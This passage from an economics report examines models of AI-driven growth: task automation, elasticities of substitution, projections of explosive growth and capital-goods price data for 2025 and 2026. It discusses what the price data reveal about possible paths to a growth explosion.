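They put software at about 2% of GDP and cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, at about a third. The table gives the multiples for three elasticities.

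| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital-labour elasticity also includes firms' ability to automate more tasks. At 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only 19% richer.

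This figure is probably too low because it holds everything else fixed. AI would free a large number of office workers for other jobs. If they doubled the workforce in physical jobs and were as productive as the existing workers, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. If the stock of capital also doubled, output would be 2.4 times its original level (own calculations). The limit on output can therefore rise, though retraining that many people and building that much capital would take years.

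### Machines and workers since 1950

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which production requires a fixed set of tasks. Machines can completely replace workers within a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.3). Machines and workers each get better at individual tasks, and general productivity raises the output of all tasks.

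In this model, gradual automation adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because a firm replaces a worker just when the machine becomes equally cheap. The gain comes afterwards, when the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Total factor productivity therefore grows at

g_TFP = b + s_K × m

where b is the growth of general productivity plus the rate at which people get better at their tasks, s_K is capital's share of income, and m is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

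Official statistics don't report b or m, but we can estimate them using the model. In American private business, a standard measure of labour's productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since 1950. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks contributed to that growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, a decline of about 1.7% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this concentration accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points of growth a year, slightly more than the entire increase. That leaves b at −0.1% a year.

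Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so m must be about 3.6 percentage points a year. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti also studied, it ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers and electronics. These are minimum estimates if the tasks that firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task still done by people. That assumption seems reasonable because tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines.

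The weakest part of the estimate is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and judge, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far each task was automated. They call this measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If automation had proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, m would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business and become negative in the software industry. The claim that machines improve at least three points a year faster than people would no longer hold.

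The numbers are also still changing. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft put the gap at five points or more in every sector, and the March version lowered that minimum to three.

### How machines can improve while their prices barely fall

Machines can get better at their work quickly even though the rental-weighted price of capital fell by only 0.4% a year after 1970. A price index tracks the cost of a machine with given characteristics. Task-level productivity, which is how much work the machine gets done, also depends on software, on how a factory organises its work, and on what engineers have learned about using the equipment. Robotera's robot became twelve times faster through improvements of this kind, with no change in the price of its hardware.

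The official figures that Jones and Tonetti use already count measured quality improvements as additional capital. Their estimate of machine productivity therefore reflects mostly improvements that statisticians did not attribute to the machines. If the price indexes had accounted for more of these improvements, they would have fallen faster, and estimated task-level productivity would have grown more slowly.

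Automation also makes rapid improvement hard to see in the aggregate, because it spreads the existing machines over more tasks. If a firm uses ten equally productive machines for twelve tasks instead of ten, each task has a sixth less machinery. When tasks are complements, this makes capital look less productive, while workers look more productive because they have fewer tasks to cover. The table splits the growth of each input's measured productivity into these parts (own calculations from Jones and Tonetti's figures). The first column includes general productivity.

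| Input | Improvement on its tasks | Effect of moving tasks from people to machines | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | +3.5% a year | −4.5% | −1.0% |
| Labour | −0.1% a year | +2.4% | +2.3% |

In the model, nearly all the progress since 1950 comes from machines, although someone looking only at the last column would conclude that machines have got worse and that workers have driven all of it.

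Even a price index that captured every improvement in machines would not show how many new tasks they take on.

### When cheaper machines lower the capital share

Cheaper capital can even move an economy away from a growth explosion. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth accelerates as capital's share of income rises towards 100%. But the economists Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that automating more tasks raises this share, while improving the machines that do already automated tasks lowers it, as Jones and Tonetti describe the result.

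A simple version of the task model shows both effects. Suppose machines do a fraction β of tasks, all tasks are otherwise alike, and a machine does a task for a fraction c of what a worker would cost. Payments to capital divided by payments to labour are then

β / (1 − β) × c^(1 − σ)

The table uses an elasticity of 0.5 (own calculations).

| Situation | Tasks done by machines | Machine's cost relative to a worker's | Capital share |
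|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Machines become half as expensive | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| They halve in cost twice more | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| The first price cut also leads to more automation | 59% | 25% | 41% |

If machines keep getting cheaper but do no new tasks, capital's share falls from 41% to 20%. A further price decline then directly adds only about half as much to output as it would have at the start. To keep capital's share at 41% after the first price cut, machines would have to take over another 9% of all tasks.

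A fall in machine prices usually makes already automated work cheaper and also leads to more automation, because machines become worth using for new tasks. The net effect depends on how many tasks a machine could do for about the same cost as a worker. If there are many, even a small price decline can lead to a lot of automation, but if machines can't do any of the remaining tasks, the decline only makes already automated work cheaper.

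Jones and Liu found that the two effects can balance, so that growth stays steady even while automation continues. This may explain why capital's share of American income rose only from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023, even though machines took over most tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had improved at the same rate but taken on no new tasks after 1950, capital's share would have fallen to nearly zero and the United States would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity growth. This estimate also relies on ChatGPT's automation rates, but the direction of the effect does not.

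### Two projections to 2075

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas. Those ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more of the work in both production and research. This creates a feedback loop in which growth pays for research that leads to more growth.

In the first projection, machines improve at the pace of the whole private business sector since 1950. Growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. Whether machines eventually do everything or people always have to do 3% of tasks makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. Later, growth explodes in the first case and falls to the rate at which people get better at their work in the second.

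In the second projection, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. In a newer version, which Charles Jones used in slides from May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which is approximately

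Φ = (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

where h is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, x is the automation rate, meaning the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g is initial output growth. Above one, each round of growth pays for enough research to make the next round larger, and growth explodes. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and g at 3%, the formula gives about 0.97. (The full model gives 0.95.) With computer-industry automation of 4% a year, it gives about 2.

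The first projection is therefore very close to the threshold, and in the January draft it was above it. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise Φ to 1.3, and halving the automation rate would lower it to about 0.6 (own calculations, with the rest of the model unchanged). Even with Φ at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but hardly any of that increase would happen by 2075. The long-run outcome is thus much less certain than the slow start.

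Jones titled the second projection "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Because it assumes that excavators, power stations and warehouses all improve like computers, it doesn't show whether cheap computing alone could cause a growth explosion. The prices of those other goods also give little reason to expect them to improve that way.

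### When AI speeds up research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion. Its model includes several research sectors, and progress in one can speed up research in another. Better software can speed up research on chips, for example, and vice versa. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

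A calculation with invented numbers shows why the connections matter. Suppose AI does all software research, so that software twice as good does twice as much research. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling the research eventually yields only 0.8 further doublings in software quality. The first doubling leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64 more, and progress fades as the total approaches five doublings. Now suppose that better software also improves chips and raises output, and this adds another 0.3 doublings in each round. Each round is then 1.1 times as large as the one before, and progress accelerates.

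A little automation outside software can therefore make a large difference. Davidson and colleagues simulated a case in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In their simulation, fitted to recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. Growth would already be extraordinary some time before then.

The economists describe the simulation as simple. It starts from fully automated software research and shows how quickly growth could explode after that, but it doesn't predict when AI will reach that point. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that different loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on their own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production, the loop with the best odds, is the one that requires building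 physical factories.

One objection is that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible. If an experiment depends on the results of the previous one, a million more AI researchers can't run both at the same time. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but perhaps later than in the standard models.

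Research can also have weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how good it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. If AI did 90% of research tasks in unlimited amounts and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, research would go ten times faster. At 99%, it would go 100 times faster (own calculations), so the last few tasks matter more than most of the earlier ones.

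Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. That is plausible for software, where a program can test another program within seconds, but less certain for a new battery or engine, which someone has to build and run.

### When physical capital can't keep up

Physical capital is central to Kording and Marinescu's 2025 Brookings working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, each of which uses capital and labour. In their model, AI grows as fast as computing, but physical capital and labour grow slowly. Because the two sectors are complements, extra intelligence becomes less and less useful, however fast AI improves. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

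AI capital also gets cheaper much faster than physical capital, so firms automate intelligence tasks first, and workers move into physical jobs. In the main simulation, wages rise at first and later fall as automation continues. Even after full automation, more physical capital keeps raising wages, while the benefit of more AI levels off.

Saturation limits what AI can add to a given amount of physical capital, as Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work wages jobs* notes in its definition. It limits growth only if physical capital keeps growing slowly. In the two-input example at the start, output with unlimited computing is twice P, so if P grows by 3% a year, output does too. If robots could build factories and power stations fast enough for P to grow by 20% a year, output would also grow by 20%, even though intelligence would be just as saturated.

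In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) show that growth can be very fast for a few years even with strong bottlenecks. The research institute of Anthropic, an AI company, published the paper, and Korinek is also one of Davidson's co-authors. The model has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and leaves out robots. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than without AI and growing by 15% a year.

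Very little of that growth comes from faster research. Physical tasks still limit research in the model, so new ideas raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues consider this a low estimate because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also note that their model can't produce a singularity. Most of the extra growth comes from AI taking over existing cognitive work, which can happen only once. The scenario can't show whether 15% growth would last, because it stops in 2030. The model also has only one kind of capital, so it can't show what happens when computing is cheap and buildings are expensive.

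### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the work that only people can do will disappear. In Jones and Tonetti's data, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. That share would halve in 41 years at an automation rate of 1.7% a year, or in about 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4% (own calculations). Davidson and colleagues instead start with all software research automated.

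Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti, predicts robots that can do most human work around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that AI systems can now transfer what they learn from one task to another, and that this broke the historical trend too recently to appear in data that end between 2017 and 2023. The best evidence for this view is rapid progress on cognitive tasks, but similar progress on physical work is still a prediction. Jones's slides cite self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after a successful desert race in 2005.

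The models also differ in what the remaining human tasks hold back. Jones and Tonetti list caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class among the tasks that people may have to do for decades. Their model combines all work into a single output, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers also limits steel production. In reality, the number of machines in mines and factories could grow rapidly while classrooms still needed people. Rewiring buildings is different, because an economy that is rapidly building factories needs many electricians.

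The elasticity between tasks still matters once the weak links are no longer human labour, because some machines improve much faster than others. Bayesian Investor goes too far in arguing that it stops mattering then. Suppose machines do all work, costs are initially split equally between computing and physical tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5. Machines get 20% better a year at computing tasks but only 1% better at physical ones. At first, their average productivity grows by 10.5% a year. As computing becomes a smaller part of total cost, this slows to 3.5% after 20 years and 1.2% after 50 (own calculations).

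So slow-improving capital can hold back productivity even when no people are involved. But it doesn't limit growth the way a fixed number of workers does, because machines can build more machines. In the earlier example, reinvesting half of output produced 12% growth without any improvement in factories or power stations.

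## What prices would show before an explosion, and what they show now

A growth explosion could begin in at least three ways. Computing could gradually replace other inputs, as in Nordhaus's model. Wages could rise until robots are worth building even though their price hasn't changed, as in Trammell and Korinek's. Or AI could take over computer-based work first and automate factories and building sites later. Capital prices would behave differently in each case, and only in the first would they fall faster and faster for decades before the explosion.

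### Gradual substitution

In the earlier example, information capital gets 10% cheaper a year while the price of other capital stays the same, so the average price falls faster as information capital's share grows. The table assumes an initial share of 10% and an elasticity of substitution of 2 between the two kinds of capital (own calculations).

| Year | Information capital's share | Fall in the average price of capital |
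|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% a year |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3% a year |
| 20 | 45% | 4.5% a year |
| 30 | 69% | 6.9% a year |

The decline in computer prices might spread to vehicles and factory machinery, and perhaps to buildings, as chips and software came to make up more of their cost. Ordinary price indexes would show this, so forecasters would have a couple of decades of warning.

### A threshold crossed by rising wages

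If rising wages alone make robots worth building, a price index for capital goods stays flat before, during and after the change.

Nordhaus's measure, the price of capital relative to wages, would even be misleading, because it would fall more slowly just as growth began to accelerate. If the capital share is 40% and wages rise 2% a year before the threshold, a robot's price relative to wages falls 2% a year. After the threshold, wages rise only as fast as general productivity, which is 1.2% a year in this example, so the robot's relative price falls only 1.2% a year (own calculation).

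A better warning sign is the hourly cost of a robot divided by the wage for the same work. This ratio is about 1.4 for Digit, assuming as before that it works two shifts at half a person's speed, and better software could bring it below one within months. An average over all tasks would not show how many are close to that threshold.

### Software first

If AI automates computer-based work first, the cost of that work falls quickly, and firms want more of everything AI runs on. Chips, memory, transformers, turbines and data centres become scarce because new factories take years to build. Their prices fall only once supply catches up, and fall a long way only if machines take over production.

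Simple supply and demand curves show the sequence. Take a capital good, such as a transformer, with

demand: Q = D × p^(−0.5)

supply: Q = (p/c)^ε

where Q is the quantity sold, p is the price, D is the strength of demand, c is the cost of production and ε measures how much supply responds to the price. In the short run ε is 0.5, because existing factories can add only a few extra shifts. In the long run it is 5. All numbers are invented, and the results are this report's own calculations.

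| Situation | Price | Quantity sold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 100 |
| Demand doubles | 200 | 141 |
| New factories open | 113 | 188 |
| Automation then halves production costs | 60 | 257 |
| Or demand returns to its old level instead | 57 | 133 |

The last two rows show alternative endings. In one, machines make transformers at half the old cost. In the other, the boom collapses and the new factories have too few customers. In both, the price ends up about 40% below where it began, but sales rise by more than a third when production is automated and fall by almost a third when the boom collapses.

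### Why rising prices are weak evidence

Capital goods prices could rise even if an explosion is approaching, because investors who expect one would bid up the price of machinery before manufacturers could produce more of it. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, add that firms may at first charge their customers more to recover what they spend on AI equipment, engineers, energy and data centres.

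But any large investment boom raises prices, whether or not the investors turn out to be right. Suppose capital goods prices would rise before 80% of explosions and during 70% of ordinary booms. Someone who gave an explosion a 10% chance before seeing prices rise should then raise that to about 11% (own calculation).

The size of the spending is more informative, at least about what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is equivalent to 2.4% of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, and no growth explosion followed.

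Higher prices can't explain most of this increase. Even if everything the five companies buy had become 14% more expensive in 2026, they would still be buying about 74% more of it (own calculation).

Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment planned through 2027. Their model adds 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether further breakthroughs follow. The calculation assumes that the companies at least break even on the last dollar they invest. If they are too optimistic, or are spending mainly to keep up with each other, the same data imply much less growth. In the basic version of the model, a unit of capital always costs one unit of output, so an AI boom raises investment without changing the price of capital.

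### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The table gives price changes from the previous quarter at annual rates, not adjusted for inflation. Industrial equipment includes turbines and transformers as well as machine tools. The figures for computers and all equipment run to the first quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Industrial equipment | Computers | All business equipment | Business structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
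| 2025, second | +4.5% | +4.1% | +3.3% | −1.0% |
| 2025, third | +8.6% | +2.4% | +5.8% | +3.4% |
| 2025, fourth | +6.9% | −0.1% | +3.4% | +5.3% |
| 2026, first | 0.0% | +14.1% | +4.1% | +3.5% |
| 2026, second | −1.4% | | | +4.1% |

Industrial equipment prices rose quickly in the second half of 2025 and then levelled off, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. A general machinery shortage should have kept pushing prices up as the boom grew. Tariffs fit the timing at least as well as a shortage does, because the Supreme Court struck many of them down in 2026. The index also averages transformers and turbines with pumps, presses and conveyor belts, so it could miss a severe shortage of power equipment.

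Computer prices followed a different course. They rose by 3.3% in the first quarter of 2026, the 14.1% annual rate in the table, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). BEA's annual figures show that they had already risen every year since 2021, though by only 6% in total. Even a small increase is a large change after decades in which computers got about 16% cheaper a year relative to consumption. Consumer prices for computers and accessories also rose, at an annual rate of 25% in the three months to October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026).

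A shortage of memory chips probably explains part of this. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026, as reported by Asianet Newsable, lists memory, chip packaging and power equipment among the shortages holding back data centres. Delays in connecting to the grid are another obstacle. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the local grids can supply. The agency still expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030, so it expects these shortages to slow the boom rather than end it.

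Prices of business structures rose every quarter from mid-2025 on, at annual rates between 3% and 6%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Over the year to the second quarter, they rose 4.2% (own calculation from the bureau's data, as revised in September 2026). Prices of business equipment as a whole rose about as much over the year to the first quarter, by the bureau's figures.

These increases are modest after adjusting for general inflation. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October 2026. The price of capital goods as a whole therefore changed little relative to consumption.

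Single quarters are an even worse guide. In the second quarter of 2026, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3%, or 3.6% without food and energy (BEA, 2026). Structures got cheaper relative to all consumption, at an annual rate of about 1%, but slightly more expensive relative to consumption without food and energy (own calculation). The difference comes entirely from food and energy prices.

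The latest release, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), allows only a rough estimate of how fast capital goods prices rose in the summer. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1%, and the prices of everything Americans bought, including capital goods and government purchases, rose at 2.7%. If consumption is two-thirds of the total, the prices of the other third rose at about 4% (own calculation). The same method gives almost 7% for the second quarter, when the prices of structures and industrial equipment rose much less, so government purchases or other items may be distorting the estimate.

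Quantities help explain the price increases. BEA's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) shows that businesses bought 14% more equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (own calculation). Higher prices and higher sales together suggest strong demand, as in the second row of the transformer example. But businesses built 2% less, according to BEA, while the price of structures rose. This combination suggests rising costs or limited capacity, although a shift from offices and warehouses to complicated data centres could also raise the average price.

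### How fast AI itself is getting cheaper

AI services have become cheaper far faster than any physical capital good. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 92%. In one of its examples, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

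AI can get cheaper while computers get more expensive, because better models need fewer calculations to produce the same answer. If a server costs 5% more than last year but a given piece of AI work costs one-thirteenth as much, each server does almost 14 times as much of that work (own calculation, assuming the server's share of the cost stays the same). BEA measures the price of the server, so its computer index leaves out most of the improvement.

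Prices seem to have fallen much more slowly for a firm that always buys the newest model. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) collected the launch prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. For a leading model, the average of the prices for reading and writing a million tokens fell from $45 in 2023 to $21 three years later. The fitted trend is a fall of 24.5% a year, but the margin of error is so wide that it includes a small increase.

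To adjust for quality, Bontadini and colleagues divide each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The adjusted price falls by 38.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 56%. Haskel (2026), one of those colleagues, puts the figure at 30% on his blog. Over three years, AI becomes about four times cheaper at 38.5% a year and about 2,200 times cheaper at Epoch AI's rate (own calculations).

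Most of the gap comes from what each estimate holds constant. Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to reach an old score, whereas Bontadini and colleagues follow the leading models as they improve. They also exclude the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 from the trend because it was priced to break into the market, although firms that switched to it did pay the lower price of $1.37 per million tokens.

The quality adjustment is also somewhat arbitrary. The index has no natural zero, and its scale is set so that two particular models score 130 and 150. Dividing these scores makes the second model 15% better. On a scale set 100 points lower, the scores would be 30 and 50, and the second model would be 67% better (own calculation). A price per completed task would avoid this problem. It would also capture changes in token use, since a model that needs ten times as many tokens for an answer costs ten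 times as much at the same token price.

Either rate of decline is fast enough to fit the first stage of the software-led path. Its effect on growth depends on how much work firms hand over to AI in response, and there is little early evidence on that. Highfill and Samuels find that in 2022 and 2023, prices in the American industries that used AI most rose about two percentage points a year more slowly than in other industries, compared with earlier trends. They do not claim that AI was the cause. Few firms used much AI in those years, and energy and supply shocks hit some industries much harder than others.

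### The rental price of AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose two measures of how far AI is spreading through the economy. One is the share of income that goes to AI capital, which they define as software, data and computing power. The other is how fast the rental price of that capital is falling, which should give earlier notice. When AI gets cheaper to rent, firms have a reason to use more of it, but they may need years to reorganise their work around it before its share of income changes.

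The rental price is the user cost defined at the beginning, measured relative to the prices that the renting firm charges. It can fall because models improve, because AI companies cut their prices, or because the firm's own prices rise. The user cost formula in the April 2026 draft has a sign error. It subtracts the rate at which AI capital gets cheaper, but it should add that rate, because an owner whose equipment is losing value needs a higher rent. With prices falling by 38.5% a year, the draft's formula would make the rent negative if interest and depreciation together were less than 38.5%. The error doesn't affect the price index, because rents and purchase prices fall at the same rate as long as interest, depreciation and the rate of price decline stay constant.

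In a shortage, the rent on capital goods can rise much more than their purchase price. Suppose a transformer costs $100,000, interest and depreciation are 5% each, and buyers expect no price change. Its user cost, or implied rent, is $10,000 a year. Then a boom doubles the price to $200,000, and buyers expect it to fall by 15% a year as new factories open. The user cost becomes 25% of $200,000, or $50,000 (own calculation). The implied rent has risen fivefold while the purchase price has only doubled, so a rental series would show the shortage much more clearly.

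Official statistics do not contain such a series for AI. When an insurer pays a cloud company to run an AI model, the national accounts usually record a running expense for the insurer and capital for the cloud company. The insurer therefore appears to use less capital than it does, and the cloud company's income from capital looks too large for the capital it uses itself. To correct this, Bontadini and colleagues treat such payments as rent on a hidden stock of capital. The 2025 international accounting standards count some long-term contracts as the customer's capital, but not ordinary pay-per-use AI.

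Falling rents would be consistent with continued slow growth. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that their price index, taken alone, points to extensive use of AI in coming years. But their estimates of how firms substitute between inputs suggest that firms have invested too little in reorganising their work and that weak links limit the gains. Haskel adds that earlier information technology was not a close substitute for workers as a whole.

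### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of an AI-driven transformation, and none of them is the price of a capital good. It kept three of the six tests in Nordhaus's 2021 article and added others. It left out the capital-output ratio because automation could raise or lower it.

Its results of July 1, 2026 are as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
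|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; two network-adjusted capital shares; growth of energy consumption |
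| Contradictory evidence | None |

The Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. To rate an indicator, it fits a straight line to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the fact that unusual years tend to follow one another. It then simulates many paths after 2019 that fluctuate around the trend's level in 2010. The Lab rates the indicator as mild evidence if its latest one-year average is higher than 80% of the simulated values, and as strong evidence if it is higher than 95%. A value in the lowest fifth counts as contradictory.

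Because the benchmark stays at its 2010 level, an indicator can be rated strong evidence without any acceleration. For example, if capital's share of income kept rising at its long-standing rate of 0.2 percentage points a year, it would be 3.2 points above the benchmark by 2026, enough for that rating. The Lab itself describes both indicators rated strong evidence as continuing old upward trends. It designed the test this way because it regards a lasting trend as evidence, but these ratings are less useful for judging whether AI has changed anything since 2022.

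Prices also indirectly affect one indicator, the share of information-processing equipment in all equipment. The Lab measures this equipment at current cost, so the share can rise simply because chips become more expensive. This effect has been small so far. Prices of information-processing equipment rose by about 4.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 4.2% for all business equipment (own calculation from indexes of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis).

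The network-adjusted capital share is the indicator most relevant to self-replicating machines. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, including those at every supplier along the chain. For product i,

n_i = k_i + Σ_j a_ij × n_j

where k_i is the part of each dollar that goes to the maker's own capital, a_ij is the part it spends on product j, and n_j is the network-adjusted share of that product.

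Suppose a robot sells for $100. The assembly plant's owners receive $20, its workers $30 and its parts suppliers $50. If 40% of what the suppliers receive ends up with owners of capital and the rest with workers, the robot's network-adjusted share is ($20 + 0.40 × $50) / $100, or 40%. If machines replace the assembly workers and the workers' $30 goes to the plant's owners, the share rises to 70%. It reaches 100% only when no company in the supply chain pays for labour, which is also what it would take for machines to make more machines without people.

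The Lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest. In the data available by July 2026, the electronics share was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share was below its peak earlier this century. An ordinary shortage could raise the electronics share without any automation, because a chipmaker's higher profits count as income from capital. The share still did not rise during the AI boom, which is fairly good evidence that electronics production was no closer to replicating itself.

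The highest share is harder to interpret because it could belong to an industry such as property, which employs few people but does not make machines. But the measure avoids the cloud problem, because it follows an insurer's payment to the cloud company and counts the cloud company's capital.

### Prices that would tell the paths apart

The following series would together distinguish the three paths much better than an average price of capital goods does.

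| Series | Gradual substitution | Rising wages | Software first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed piece of AI work | Steady fall | No change needed | Very fast fall at the start |
| Hourly rent of AI chips | Steady fall | No change needed | High during the shortage, then a fast fall |
| Transformers, turbines and data-centre construction | Flat at first, then a slow fall | Flat | Rise, then a fall with growing sales |
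| Machine tools and robots of given ability | Fall that speeds up | Flat | Flat or rising, then a fast fall |
| Hourly cost of robot work divided by the wage for the same task | Steady fall as machines get cheaper | Steady fall as wages rise | Sudden fall as software improves |

Current prices fit gradual substitution badly, because equipment as a whole is no longer getting cheaper and computers are getting more expensive. They fit the beginning of the software-led path, when AI is very cheap but computers and buildings are expensive. But an ordinary investment boom in a useful new technology would produce the same prices at this stage. Rising wages could also bring robots closer to the threshold without affecting most of these series, and nobody publishes the hourly cost of robot work for a broad range of tasks.

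The software-led path and an ordinary boom would start to look different when the shortages end. If the prices of transformers and machine tools fell well below their pre-boom levels while sales kept growing and the network-adjusted capital share of their makers rose towards 100%, machines would be taking over the production of machines. If prices and sales fell together, the boom would have ended. Makers of electrical equipment and machinery would be more informative than electronics makers, because a self-replicating economy needs far more of what they make.
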